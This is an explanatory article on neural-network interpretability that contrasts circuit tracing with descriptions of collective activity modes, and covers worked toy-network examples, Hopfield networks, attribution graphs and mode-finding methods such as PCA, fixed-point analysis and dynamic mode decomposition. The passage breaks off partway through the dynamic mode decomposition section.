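# Explaining Neural Networks by Collective Modes and by Circuits

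## What are collective modes and circuits?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many simple units. Engineers choose how the units are laid out, and a training procedure then adjusts the strength of every connection until the outputs are good. The resulting program consists of these learned numbers, which can number in the billions, rather than rules written by engineers. Interpretability research tries to explain how such a program gets from input to output.

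A circuit is a set of network parts and the connections through which activity in one part produces activity in the next. A collective mode is a pattern of activity that many units share. An explanation by modes describes how strongly each pattern is present and how that strength changes as the network runs. Physicists have long used this approach. A guitar string, for example, contains an enormous number of atoms, but a short list of vibration patterns, each with its own pitch and rate of fading, describes most of the string's motion.

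### Neurons, states and directions

A neuron in an artificial network takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection) and adds up the results. It then usually passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation.

A network's activation state is the list of all its activations at one moment. With two neurons, the state is a point on a sheet of graph paper. With a thousand neurons, it is a point in a space with a thousand axes, where distances and angles work as they do on paper. As the network runs, the point moves along a path called a trajectory. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.7 of one minus 0.2 of another. A state's measurement along a direction is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by its weight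 in that combination.

Circuit research already depends on directions. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier and proposed that its basic units are features, each one a direction in the activation space of a layer. A single neuron often represents a feature, such as a curve at a particular angle. But they also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common. Connections between such "polysemantic" neurons are hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, their connection stands for 25 possible relations. Circuit researchers therefore moved from neurons to directions, which may separate the meanings.

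Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the original network. In one of their examples, features for wheels and windows feed into a feature for cars.

### A network of two neurons

The difference between the two kinds of explanation is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand. Call the activations of its two neurons x₁ and x₂. At every step each neuron keeps 0.6 of its own value and receives 0.3 of the other's:

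x₁(t+1) = 0.6 x₁(t) + 0.3 x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.3 x₁(t) + 0.6 x₂(t)

In matrix form this is x(t+1) = Wx(t), with W = [[0.6, 0.3], [0.3, 0.6]]. The update is linear, so the arithmetic is exact.

The two equations are the circuit. They say which neuron acts on which and how strongly. Now add them, and then subtract one from the other:

x₁(t+1) + x₂(t+1) = 0.9 (x₁(t) + x₂(t))

x₁(t+1) − x₂(t+1) = 0.3 (x₁(t) − x₂(t))

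Each step multiplies the sum by 0.9 and the difference by 0.3, and neither quantity affects the other. Starting from x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the network runs as follows.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.378 | 0.351 | 0.729 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.332 | 0.324 | 0.656 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.296 | 0.294 | 0.590 | 0.002 |

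After five steps, the difference between the two neurons' values is nearly zero, so their sum alone describes the state to within about 1%.

The mathematical names for this are eigenvector and eigenvalue. An eigenvector of W is a pattern that W rescales without changing its proportions, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor; in symbols, Wv = λv. Apply W to the pattern (1, 1), both neurons equally active, and the result is (0.9, 0.9). Apply it to (1, −1), one neuron up and the other down, and the result is (0.3, −0.3). So the network has two modes, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.3. The sum and the difference are their mode coordinates, the weighted sums that measure how strongly each mode is present. (W is symmetric, and this makes the weights in the coordinate match the pattern in the mode. In a network with lopsided connections they generally differ.)

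A pattern decays if its eigenvalue is between 0 and 1 and grows if it is above 1. A negative eigenvalue makes the pattern flip sign at every step. Some matrices have pairs of complex eigenvalues, which make the state circle in a plane, much as the position and speed of a pendulum do.

Both descriptions give the same answers, but they take different amounts of work. Suppose neuron 1 starts at 1 and neuron 2 at 0, and we want neuron 2's value five steps later. Using the circuit, we follow every route the activity can take. There are 16 routes, because the activity can be at either neuron at each of the four steps in between. Multiplying the weights along each route and adding the 16 products gives 0.294. Using modes, we write the starting state (1, 0) as half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so the answer is half of 0.9⁵ minus half of 0.3⁵, which is also 0.294. Modes take less work here, but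 the circuit is easier to use if we cut the connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2. We can see at once from the circuit that neuron 2 will stay at zero and neuron 1 will fall to 0.6 of its previous value at each step, whereas we would have to work out new modes.

In this network every state shrinks towards (0, 0). That point is a fixed point, because the update rule leaves it unchanged, and an attractor, because nearby states move back to it. Realistic networks are non-linear, so no single matrix describes them everywhere. Close to a given state, though, a matrix called the Jacobian describes how a small change now alters the state one step later, and researchers can look for its eigenvectors as above. For the two-neuron network, the Jacobian is W.

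### How a mode differs from a feature

A meaningful direction in activation space is a mode only if there is also a rule for how the activity along it changes. Feature directions and modes can both involve thousands of neurons, and we measure both with a weighted sum.

In the two-neuron network, x₁ alone is a direction, but its present value does not determine its next value. x₁ is 1 in both (1, 0) and (1, 1), yet one step later it is 0.6 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The present value of the sum x₁ + x₂ does determine its next value. For example, every state whose sum is 1 has a sum of 0.9 one step later.

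Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model along which French text scores high and English text scores low. The model's activity therefore carries information about language. This feature may also be a mode, but showing that takes separate evidence that the score at one moment determines the score at the next. In large non-linear networks, the test also has to be looser than in the toy case, because the rule may hold only approximately, only in one region of the space, or only for a handful of coordinates jointly.

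### The residual stream and three kinds of time

"The next step" has an obvious meaning for two neurons that keep updating each other, but not for a language model.

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a list and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running list the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is just the sum of the original list and everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers also carry information from one token's stream to another's.

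Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, and rotating the matrices that act on it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So no single coordinate, such as the 300th, has a special meaning, and a wiring diagram of a transformer has to use directions or subspaces (such as a line or a plane within the larger space). *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that earlier layers add features to the stream within low-dimensional subspaces, and later layers read them from those subspaces.

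A mode's rule of change can run over three kinds of time.

- **Recurrent steps.** A recurrent network feeds its own state back into itself and applies the same weights each time, as the two-neuron network does. An eigenvalue of 0.9 then has its plain meaning, step after step.
- **Layers.** A transformer sends each token's list through its layers in order, and usually every layer has different weights. A pattern that grows between layers 10 and 11 may shrink between 11 and 12. Comparison across layers still makes sense, because all of them add to the same stream.
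- **Generated tokens.** A language model produces one token, appends it to the text and runs again with the same weights. What carries over is the text so far and the results computed for it, and the choice of token often involves chance.

To say that a language model has a slowly decaying mode therefore means little until one adds which clock is running.

Experiments can test how closely a stack of layers resembles the repeated steps of a recurrent network. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) cites studies of ResNets, image networks that also keep a running sum from layer to layer. Removing an entire layer from a ResNet often does surprisingly little harm, as one would expect if each layer only slightly refined a shared estimate. Later work found similar behaviour in language models. The paper concludes that these findings are incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.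 This seems too strong, because a circuit with several parallel routes would also keep working after losing one layer, and the residual stream provides many such routes.

### Interventions

Activity that accompanies a behaviour may not help cause it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing part of the network's state during a run and observing the effect. The usual interventions are ablation (setting part of the state to zero or removing it), activation patching (replacing an activation with one from a different run) and adding a vector (shifting the state along a chosen direction).

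All three work on the two-neuron network. After one step from (1, 0), its state is (0.6, 0.3), so the sum is 0.9 and the difference is 0.3.

Ablating neuron 2 changes the state to (0.6, 0), which lowers the sum to 0.6 and doubles the difference to 0.6. For patching, we copy neuron 2's value of 0.6 into the first run from a second run that began at (0, 1) and has now reached (0.3, 0.6). The first run's state becomes (0.6, 0.6), so the difference is zero and the neurons stay equal from then on. Adding the vector (0.15, −0.15) to the original state instead gives (0.75, 0.15), which doubles the difference but leaves the sum at 0.9.

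In this example, changing either neuron changes both modes, and changing either mode changes both neurons. This is harmless when everything is known, but it is a problem in a large network. An experiment that changes behaviour by pushing along a direction also changes thousands of neurons, and one that ablates a neuron also shifts every mode to which that neuron contributes.

### From Hopfield's memory network to language models

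Physicists were used to the idea that a system's natural modes can look very unlike its parts, which John Hopfield had helped to establish. In the late 1950s, he showed that light passing through a crystal mixes with the crystal's own excitations, and that the mixtures are what persist and travel independently (Bialek, 2024, *Moving boundaries*). Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, then asked whether large collections of simple neurons might compute collectively in a similar way. This work earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

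Hopfield's network is a memory that restores a whole item from a part of it. His example was a journal reference, which the network should complete from only a co-author's name and the year. Each neuron is either on or off. At random moments it adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total is above a threshold, or off if it is below. Earlier researchers had studied networks of this kind. Hopfield concentrated on symmetric connections, where neuron i acts on neuron j exactly as strongly as j acts on i. One can then define a quantity, analogous to energy in physics, that no update increases, so the network settles into a fixed point, a state that further updates don't change. One can choose the connections so that the patterns to be stored are fixed points.

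The recipe for the connections is short. Write on as +1 and off as −1, and suppose the network has N neurons and should store three patterns a, b and c. The connection between neurons i and j is then

Jᵢⱼ = (aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ + cᵢcⱼ) / N

so two neurons that agree in most of the patterns excite each other. Now define the overlap of the current state with pattern a as m_a = (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N) / N. It equals 1 when the state matches the pattern exactly, and it is close to 0 when the two are unrelated. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, show that one can rewrite the update rule in terms of overlaps alone. Leaving out a small self-connection term, it becomes

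next xᵢ = sign(aᵢ m_a + bᵢ m_b + cᵢ m_c)

In the rewritten rule, each neuron's update depends on three numbers, the overlaps, instead of a sum over all the other neurons. The overlaps are mode coordinates and together follow their own update rule. Unlike the sum and difference, they do not evolve separately, because the sign function makes the largest overlap grow at the expense of the rest. In a simulation that Yampolskaya and Mehta describe, with 200 neurons and three patterns, the overlap that started largest rose to 1 and the other two fell to 0.

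Hopfield measured how many patterns the network could store. With 100 neurons and five stored patterns, the patterns were almost always stable. When he stored 15, about half of them still settled to within five errors of the original, and the rest ended up in quite different states. He put the capacity at roughly 0.15 patterns per neuron. With 30 neurons and five patterns, slightly above that capacity, about 10% of runs from random starting states ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

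In neuroscience the population view gained support later. CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), the outline of a conference session, attributes this to new recordings of many cells at the same time and to the failure of single-cell activity to explain many cognitive phenomena. Two of the session's speakers, David Barack and John Krakauer, had drawn the contrast in its title in 2021. A Sherringtonian explanation, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, is given in terms of specific cells and the connections between them. A Hopfieldian explanation is given in terms of spaces of population activity and how the population's state moves through them.

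For example, a monkey might watch drifting dots and signal with its eyes which way they move. In a Sherringtonian account, cells that respond to motion excite cells that add up the evidence, and the eyes move when these reach a threshold. A Hopfieldian account represents the activity of the whole population as one point, which moves along one axis for the strength of the motion and another for the choice. Supporters of either account can accept that single cells and populations both matter. They disagree about which should explain the behaviour directly and which should be used only afterwards, to explain how the first explanation works.

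Zou and colleagues applied the contrast to AI. They classed circuit research as Sherringtonian and proposed a Hopfieldian counterpart, representation engineering, whose basic unit is patterns of activity across the network rather than the connections between neurons. They state that "Hopfieldian" does not mean that language models are Hopfield networks. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe the same split as bottom-up versus top-down.

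Representation engineering adopted only part of the Hopfieldian idea. In the basic procedure, researchers show a model texts that differ in some respect, such as honesty, record its activity, and fit a direction that tracks the difference. Zou and colleagues also plot trajectories, but the main product is a direction along which to measure or shift the activity. By the test above, that is a feature direction until someone shows that its strength follows a rule of its own.

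## What does tracing a circuit show, and what does it miss?

In the two-neuron network, the circuit was just the pair of update equations, so there was nothing to search for. A language model's weights also give researchers its complete wiring, but that wiring has billions of connections. In circuit tracing, researchers search for the parts that matter to one behaviour, hoping that they are few.

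### From a behaviour to a circuit

To trace a circuit, researchers start with a behaviour and a contrast. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). For the contrast, they change the sentence as little as they can while changing the right answer. If the second half reads "Mary gave a drink to", the continuation should be "John". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and researchers can track the margin, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

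Next they represent the network as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer, each of which moves its own kind of information between tokens) and MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention layers). Every node adds its output to the residual stream, so it can affect any node in a later layer. Each of these links is an edge. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 of these nodes in five small language models. With single MLP neurons as the nodes instead, they counted between 229,376 and 350,208.

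The researchers then use activation patching. They run the first sentence again, but replace one node's activation with the one from the run on the second sentence. If the margin falls, that node carried something that differs between the sentences. Patching an edge works the same way, except that only one later node receives the copied activation. Patching doesn't reveal the role of anything the sentences share, such as most of their grammar, because it leaves that unchanged. So a circuit explains the contrast between two sentences, and comparing the first sentence with a different one can give a different circuit.

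Patching takes one run per node, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. A shortcut estimates all the effects together:

estimated effect = (activation in second run − activation in first run) × (change in margin per unit of activation)

If a neuron's activation goes from 2 to 5, and the margin drops by 0.1 for each extra unit, the estimated effect is a drop of 0.3. This estimate assumes the network responds linearly. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two runs.

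The researchers keep the nodes with the largest effects as a candidate circuit, then test it. Ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour (necessity), and ablating everything else should leave the behaviour intact (sufficiency).

Both tests depend on what "ablating" means. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, as it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to rephrasings and new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons belong in a circuit for capital cities. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with the values they take on questions about other capitals, the margin barely moved. The activations were nearly the same on every question: their typical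 size was 2.53 and their typical deviation from the average was 0.12. The model needs the roughly constant output of these neurons, but there is no sign that they carry information about particular capitals.

Ablation can also understate a part's role. In some models, when researchers ablate the attention heads that normally perform a function, later heads take over and the output hardly changes.

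### Attribution graphs

Polysemantic neurons make such a graph hard to read. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method that instead traces a more readable substitute for the model. The researchers train a component called a transcoder to reproduce what the MLP blocks compute, using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are called features, and people can often name what activates one. Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives the substitute, called the replacement model.

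The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers calculate the difference between what the original MLP blocks produced and what the features reproduce, and they add it back. These differences are the error terms. They also fix the attention patterns (which token draws on which) at their values from the original run. On that one prompt, the replacement then matches the original exactly, and the input to every feature becomes a plain sum:

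input to a feature = Σ (activation of an earlier feature × connection weight) + contributions from the input tokens + contributions from error terms + a constant

An attribution graph shows these sums, pruned to the contributions that most affect the output. If error terms make up most of a sum, the graph explains little of it, because error terms have no interpretation. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the attention patterns are held fixed.

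A more basic worry is that the replacement model might reach the right output through a different computation than the original. To test this, the researchers suppress or boost a feature's direction in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes the best-known example, a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Anthropic's model Claude replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Researchers found that features for candidate rhymes were already active at the break between the lines, before Claude had written any of its reply. They had expected it to arrive at a rhyme only at the end of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they replaced it with a feature for "green",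 Claude wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The "green" result is more telling because the words before "green" also changed to fit the new ending. That is hard to explain if the feature merely accompanies a choice the model makes later.

Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even in the successful cases, they said, the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

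### One task, a thousand examples

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, but people usually want to know how a model does a whole task. Li and Subramani tested whether the circuit for one example helps predict the circuit for another. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every node and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appeared in at least half of these per-example circuits.

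They measured consistency and specificity. Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity compares how much accuracy on a task falls when they ablate its own circuit with how much it falls on average when they ablate another task's circuit. They ran everything with both EAP-IG and a second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP).

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Single neurons, EAP-IG | Single neurons, RelP |
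|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that recurs | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra damage from ablating the task's own circuit (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and blocks are stable from example to example, but under EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit does nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, but very few of the neurons in one example's circuit recur in others. An example's circuit contains roughly 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, and for the median task, only about one in 25 of them also belongs to the task's circuit.

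The result for heads and blocks is the less surprising of the two, because ablating one MLP block silences thousands of neurons and will hurt performance on many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 nodes appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the other three was an attention head that mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani ablated only the addition nodes not shared with the paired task, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%.

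The neuron result is harder to interpret. Two science questions call for different facts, so they probably use different neurons, and reuse was indeed higher for the colour and Boolean tasks, whose examples are more alike. A pattern across many neurons may also recur reliably even if no single neuron does. Li and Subramani did not test for this, and they say that their results apply less directly to methods that change directions in activation space. They also tried features from a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into many features, few of which are active at a time) in Gemma-2-2B. Like neurons, these features were specific to the task, and they were only slightly more consistent.

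The circuit found also depends heavily on the scoring method. The two methods' head-and-block circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, where 0 means no nodes in common and 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A claim to have found "the" circuit for a task therefore needs to specify the kind of node and the scoring method.

### Are small parts the wrong place to begin?

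Some critics would have predicted these difficulties. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak non-linear connections. Scientists who study such systems start from large-scale properties. Meteorologists, for example, do not track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution.

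Their second argument is that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation must be short enough for a person to understand. They suggest that if a paragraph could replace the model, engineers could have built something far smaller. A short explanation will capture the general pattern but leave out the unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind spent months on one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the parts they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In 2025 Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead.

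The argument about size overlooks that an explanation of one behaviour can be short even if the model is not. Tracing the rhyme in a couplet, for example, is not an attempt to explain all of Claude. A short list of collective patterns also leaves out odd cases, so the objection applies to that approach as much as to circuits. In the weather analogy, forecasters can ignore molecules because pressure, temperature and wind follow rules of their own. Researchers have to do more than call a language model a complex system to establish that it has quantities like that.

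Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the strongest recent case for small parts on 15 October 2026 in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In*, which presented a neuron that fires for cat faces and car fronts as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. His essay withdraws that reading. He looked at the old images again for a single thing they might have in common, and his answer was a V shape. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

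Cammarata explains polysemantic neurons by suggesting that a neuron comes to detect related things as it learns, which he calls recursive generalisation. One language neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, which turned out to be "pr" words when he decoded them. On this view, a neuron is often called "polysemantic" because nobody has yet worked out what its triggers have in common.

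His main figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, where he could interpret only 1.7% of neurons in 2023, and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Zvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The models differ, and so does the standard for counting a neuron as understood.

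Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagrees with that standard. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay counts too much as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is a real risk, because an inventive enough person can find something in common between almost any two things. A fair test would be to write down the proposed meaning first and then check whether it predicts which new inputs activate the neuron. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and promises a technical companion paper.

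Nanda also objects that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, and that a neuron with a harmless meaning may do something quite different in combination with others. A successful audit would not remove this objection. Even a readable neuron can be very narrow. One of Cammarata's neurons tracks a feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. If most neurons are that specialised, two examples of the same task will use different neurons, which is roughly what Li and Subramani found. Readable neurons would then make each example easier to explain without providing a circuit for the task.

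### How many parts act together, and how a disturbance spreads

An experiment in Cammarata's essay raises the question of combinations. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle with "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*. Goodfire used an attribution graph to find a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. Removing them lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, and the model answered "Simba", the hero, instead. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability at 0.91.

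The group clearly matters, but the result does not show whether all 18 neurons are necessary. Yavuz looked into this question in three smaller models, using neurons he selected himself. He wrote questions that a model has to solve in two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases the model came to prefer the halfway answer, and it never did when he used random neurons. Part of this effect is general disruption, since activations from an unrelated two-step question also considerably lowered the final answer's margin over the halfway answer.

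Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. For some questions, one neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between more and less sure after seeing some of the data. A drawing of the 12 neurons and their connections would be correct in all these cases, but it would not show whether the group works as one unit or contains several units that can replace each other.

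It is also unclear how often a small group of neurons is enough to support a computation. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes an automated search of Llama-3.1-8B for groups of at most 128 neurons that support a shared computation. Such groups passed tests of necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. The successes include grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. For the other prompts, the computation may involve more neurons, or the search may have missed the right ones.

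A circuit also doesn't readily show whether a small disturbance will grow or shrink. In the two-neuron network, a nudge of 0.01 to neuron 1 shrinks to about 0.0006 after twenty steps. If the weight of the connections between the neurons is raised from 0.3 to 0.5, the same nudge grows to about 0.034, even though the diagram has the same neurons and arrows and every weight is still below 1. The nudge grows because the network now multiplies the sum of the two activations by 1.1 at each step instead of 0.9. This factor can't be read from any single connection. It has to be calculated by combining the weights, which requires specialized methods in a network with thousands of neurons and non-linear responses.

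## How are collective modes found?

We found the modes of the two-neuron network by adding its two equations and subtracting one from the other. That trick doesn't work for thousands of neurons with a non-linear update rule, so researchers use four main methods instead. Principal component analysis and dynamic mode decomposition need only recordings of the network's activity, while fixed-point analysis and layer Jacobians start from the network's update rule.

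### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activity varies most. Researchers record M activation states x, subtract their average x̄, and compute the covariance matrix

C = (1/M) Σ (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ

The eigenvectors of C are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the activity along its eigenvector. Researchers usually keep only the few components with the most variance.

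This assumes that whatever varies most matters most, which can be badly wrong. Suppose two neurons have four equally common states, and the network answers "yes" whenever neuron 1 is more active than neuron 2.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 | yes |
| 9 | 11 | no |
| −9 | −11 | yes |
| −11 | −9 | no |

The variance is 200 along the direction (1, 1), where the neurons rise together, and 2 along (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls. The first component has 99% of the variance but no effect on the answer. Keeping only that component turns both (11, 9) and (9, 11) into (10, 10), which removes the difference between "yes" and "no".

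Fluid dynamicists have long known of this problem. They call PCA "proper orthogonal decomposition", and *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Tu, Rowley and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with a "balanced" version that looks for the patterns that matter most to how inputs affect outputs. The balanced version requires defining the inputs and outputs, whereas PCA needs only the recordings.

PCA also doesn't use the order of the recorded states. Shuffling them leaves C unchanged, so the components can't show whether a pattern decays, grows or oscillates. Showing that a component is a mode requires one of the other methods.

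### Fixed-point analysis

Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a method for recurrent networks that looks for places where the state hardly moves. Their networks change continuously, at a rate F(x) that depends on the present state x. They define

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. If a network updates in steps, we can take F(x) to be the next state minus the present one. In the two-neuron network, F is (−0.4, 0.3) at the state (1, 0), so q is 0.125 there, and q is 0 at (0, 0).

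Each search starts from a state that the network passes through while doing its task. An optimisation program adjusts that state, keeping the weights fixed, until q stops falling. This finds only one low point of q, so researchers run hundreds of searches. Sussillo and Barak started from 600 states of a 1,000-neuron network trained to store three bits, and found 26 distinct fixed points.

Running the network until it settles would be simpler, but this finds only attractors and misses saddle points, which pull the state in along some directions and push it away along others. A saddle often lies on the border between states that end up at different attractors, so it can be where a network's decision gets made.

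At each point found, the researchers compute the Jacobian and its eigenvalues. In continuous time an eigenvalue is a rate rather than a multiplier, so a mode decays if its eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive. (For complex eigenvalues, the real part decides.) Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with two variables:

rate of change of x₁ = (1 − x₁²) x₂

rate of change of x₂ = x₁/2 − x₂

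This system has three fixed points. At (1, ½) and (−1, −½) both eigenvalues are −1, so they are attractors. At (0, 0) the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37, so it is a saddle. A state that starts near (0, 0) leaves along the growing direction and ends at one of the attractors, depending on which side it started on.

The linear description holds only near the point where one computes it. For a small displacement δ from a point x*,

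F(x* + δ) ≈ F(x*) + Jδ + terms in δ² and higher

where J is the Jacobian at x*. The description is useful when Jδ is larger than the other terms. At a fixed point F(x*) is zero, so δ only has to be small. At a slow point, where q is small but not zero, δ must also be large enough for Jδ to outweigh the remaining speed.

Slow points are worth keeping, as another of Sussillo and Barak's examples shows:

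rate of change of x₁ = x₂ − x₁² − 0.55

rate of change of x₂ = x₁ − x₂

This system has no fixed points, but q has a local minimum at (0.5, 0.65), where both rates of change are −0.15 and the Jacobian's eigenvalues are −2 and 0. States near this point move quickly onto a line and then drift slowly along it, so many trajectories pass through the same narrow channel. A search for only true fixed points would miss this point.

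The method's usual failures come from this local view. A search can miss a fixed point if none of its starting states lead there, and it can find points that play no part in the task. Each point also belongs to one fixed input and may disappear when the input changes. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a network behaves qualitatively like its linear description near a fixed point, but only if no mode lies exactly on the border between growth and decay. A mode that stores a value indefinitely, one of the most interesting cases, lies on that border, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

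In early versions of the method, researchers also had to work out derivatives by hand for each type of network. Golub and Sussillo (2018) released *FixedPointFinder*, software that computes them automatically, including for the more complicated recurrent networks common in practice.

### Choosing the point to expand around

Fixed-point analysis gives a researcher a list of points, each with its own linear rule. To describe a whole run, the researcher must decide which rule applies at each moment. They usually choose the rule of the nearest point, but it isn't guaranteed to be the right one. Small errors also build up when the linear rules run on their own, and the predicted trajectory drifts from the real one. Some earlier studies avoided this drift by restarting from the network's true state after each step.

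Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, address both problems with a model called JSLDS. They train a second, small network alongside the recurrent network. It takes the current state and outputs the point eₜ around which to linearise. The simplified system then follows the rule

aₜ = eₜ + J(eₜ)(aₜ₋₁ − eₜ) + a linear response to the input

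where aₜ is its state and J(eₜ) is the recurrent network's Jacobian at eₜ. Training reduces four quantities together: the recurrent network's errors on the task, the simplified system's errors on the task, the distance between the two systems' states, and the distance that the recurrent network would move from eₜ in one step. The last of these pushes eₜ towards a fixed point or slow point.

Smith and colleagues compared JSLDS with ordinary fixed-point analysis on runs they had not used in training. They measured error as the distance between the true and predicted states, divided by the true state's size. JSLDS had much smaller errors, even though it had to simulate each run from beginning to end while the ordinary method was given the true state before every prediction.

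Part of this improvement comes from changing the network. On a three-bit memory task, a recurrent network trained with JSLDS had a different arrangement of fixed points from one trained without it. When Smith and colleagues took an ordinary trained network and continued training it with JSLDS, its fixed points also changed. On a task where the network had to add up one of two inputs, the arrangement stayed much the same. JSLDS is therefore a good way to train a network that is easier to explain, but its explanation may not fit a network already trained without it.

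### Dynamic mode decomposition

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) estimates modes from recordings, without access to the weights. Researchers put recorded states side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and put the state that followed each one in the same column of a matrix Y. They then look for a matrix A that turns every state into its successor as closely as possible:

Y ≈ AX, with the solution A = YX⁺

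X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. When no A fits exactly, this solution minimizes the sum of squared errors. The eigenvectors of A are the DMD modes. Only the pairing of each state with its successor matters, so researchers can combine pairs from many runs.

We can try this on the two-neuron network using just three states from its first run, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.45, 0.36). The two pairs give

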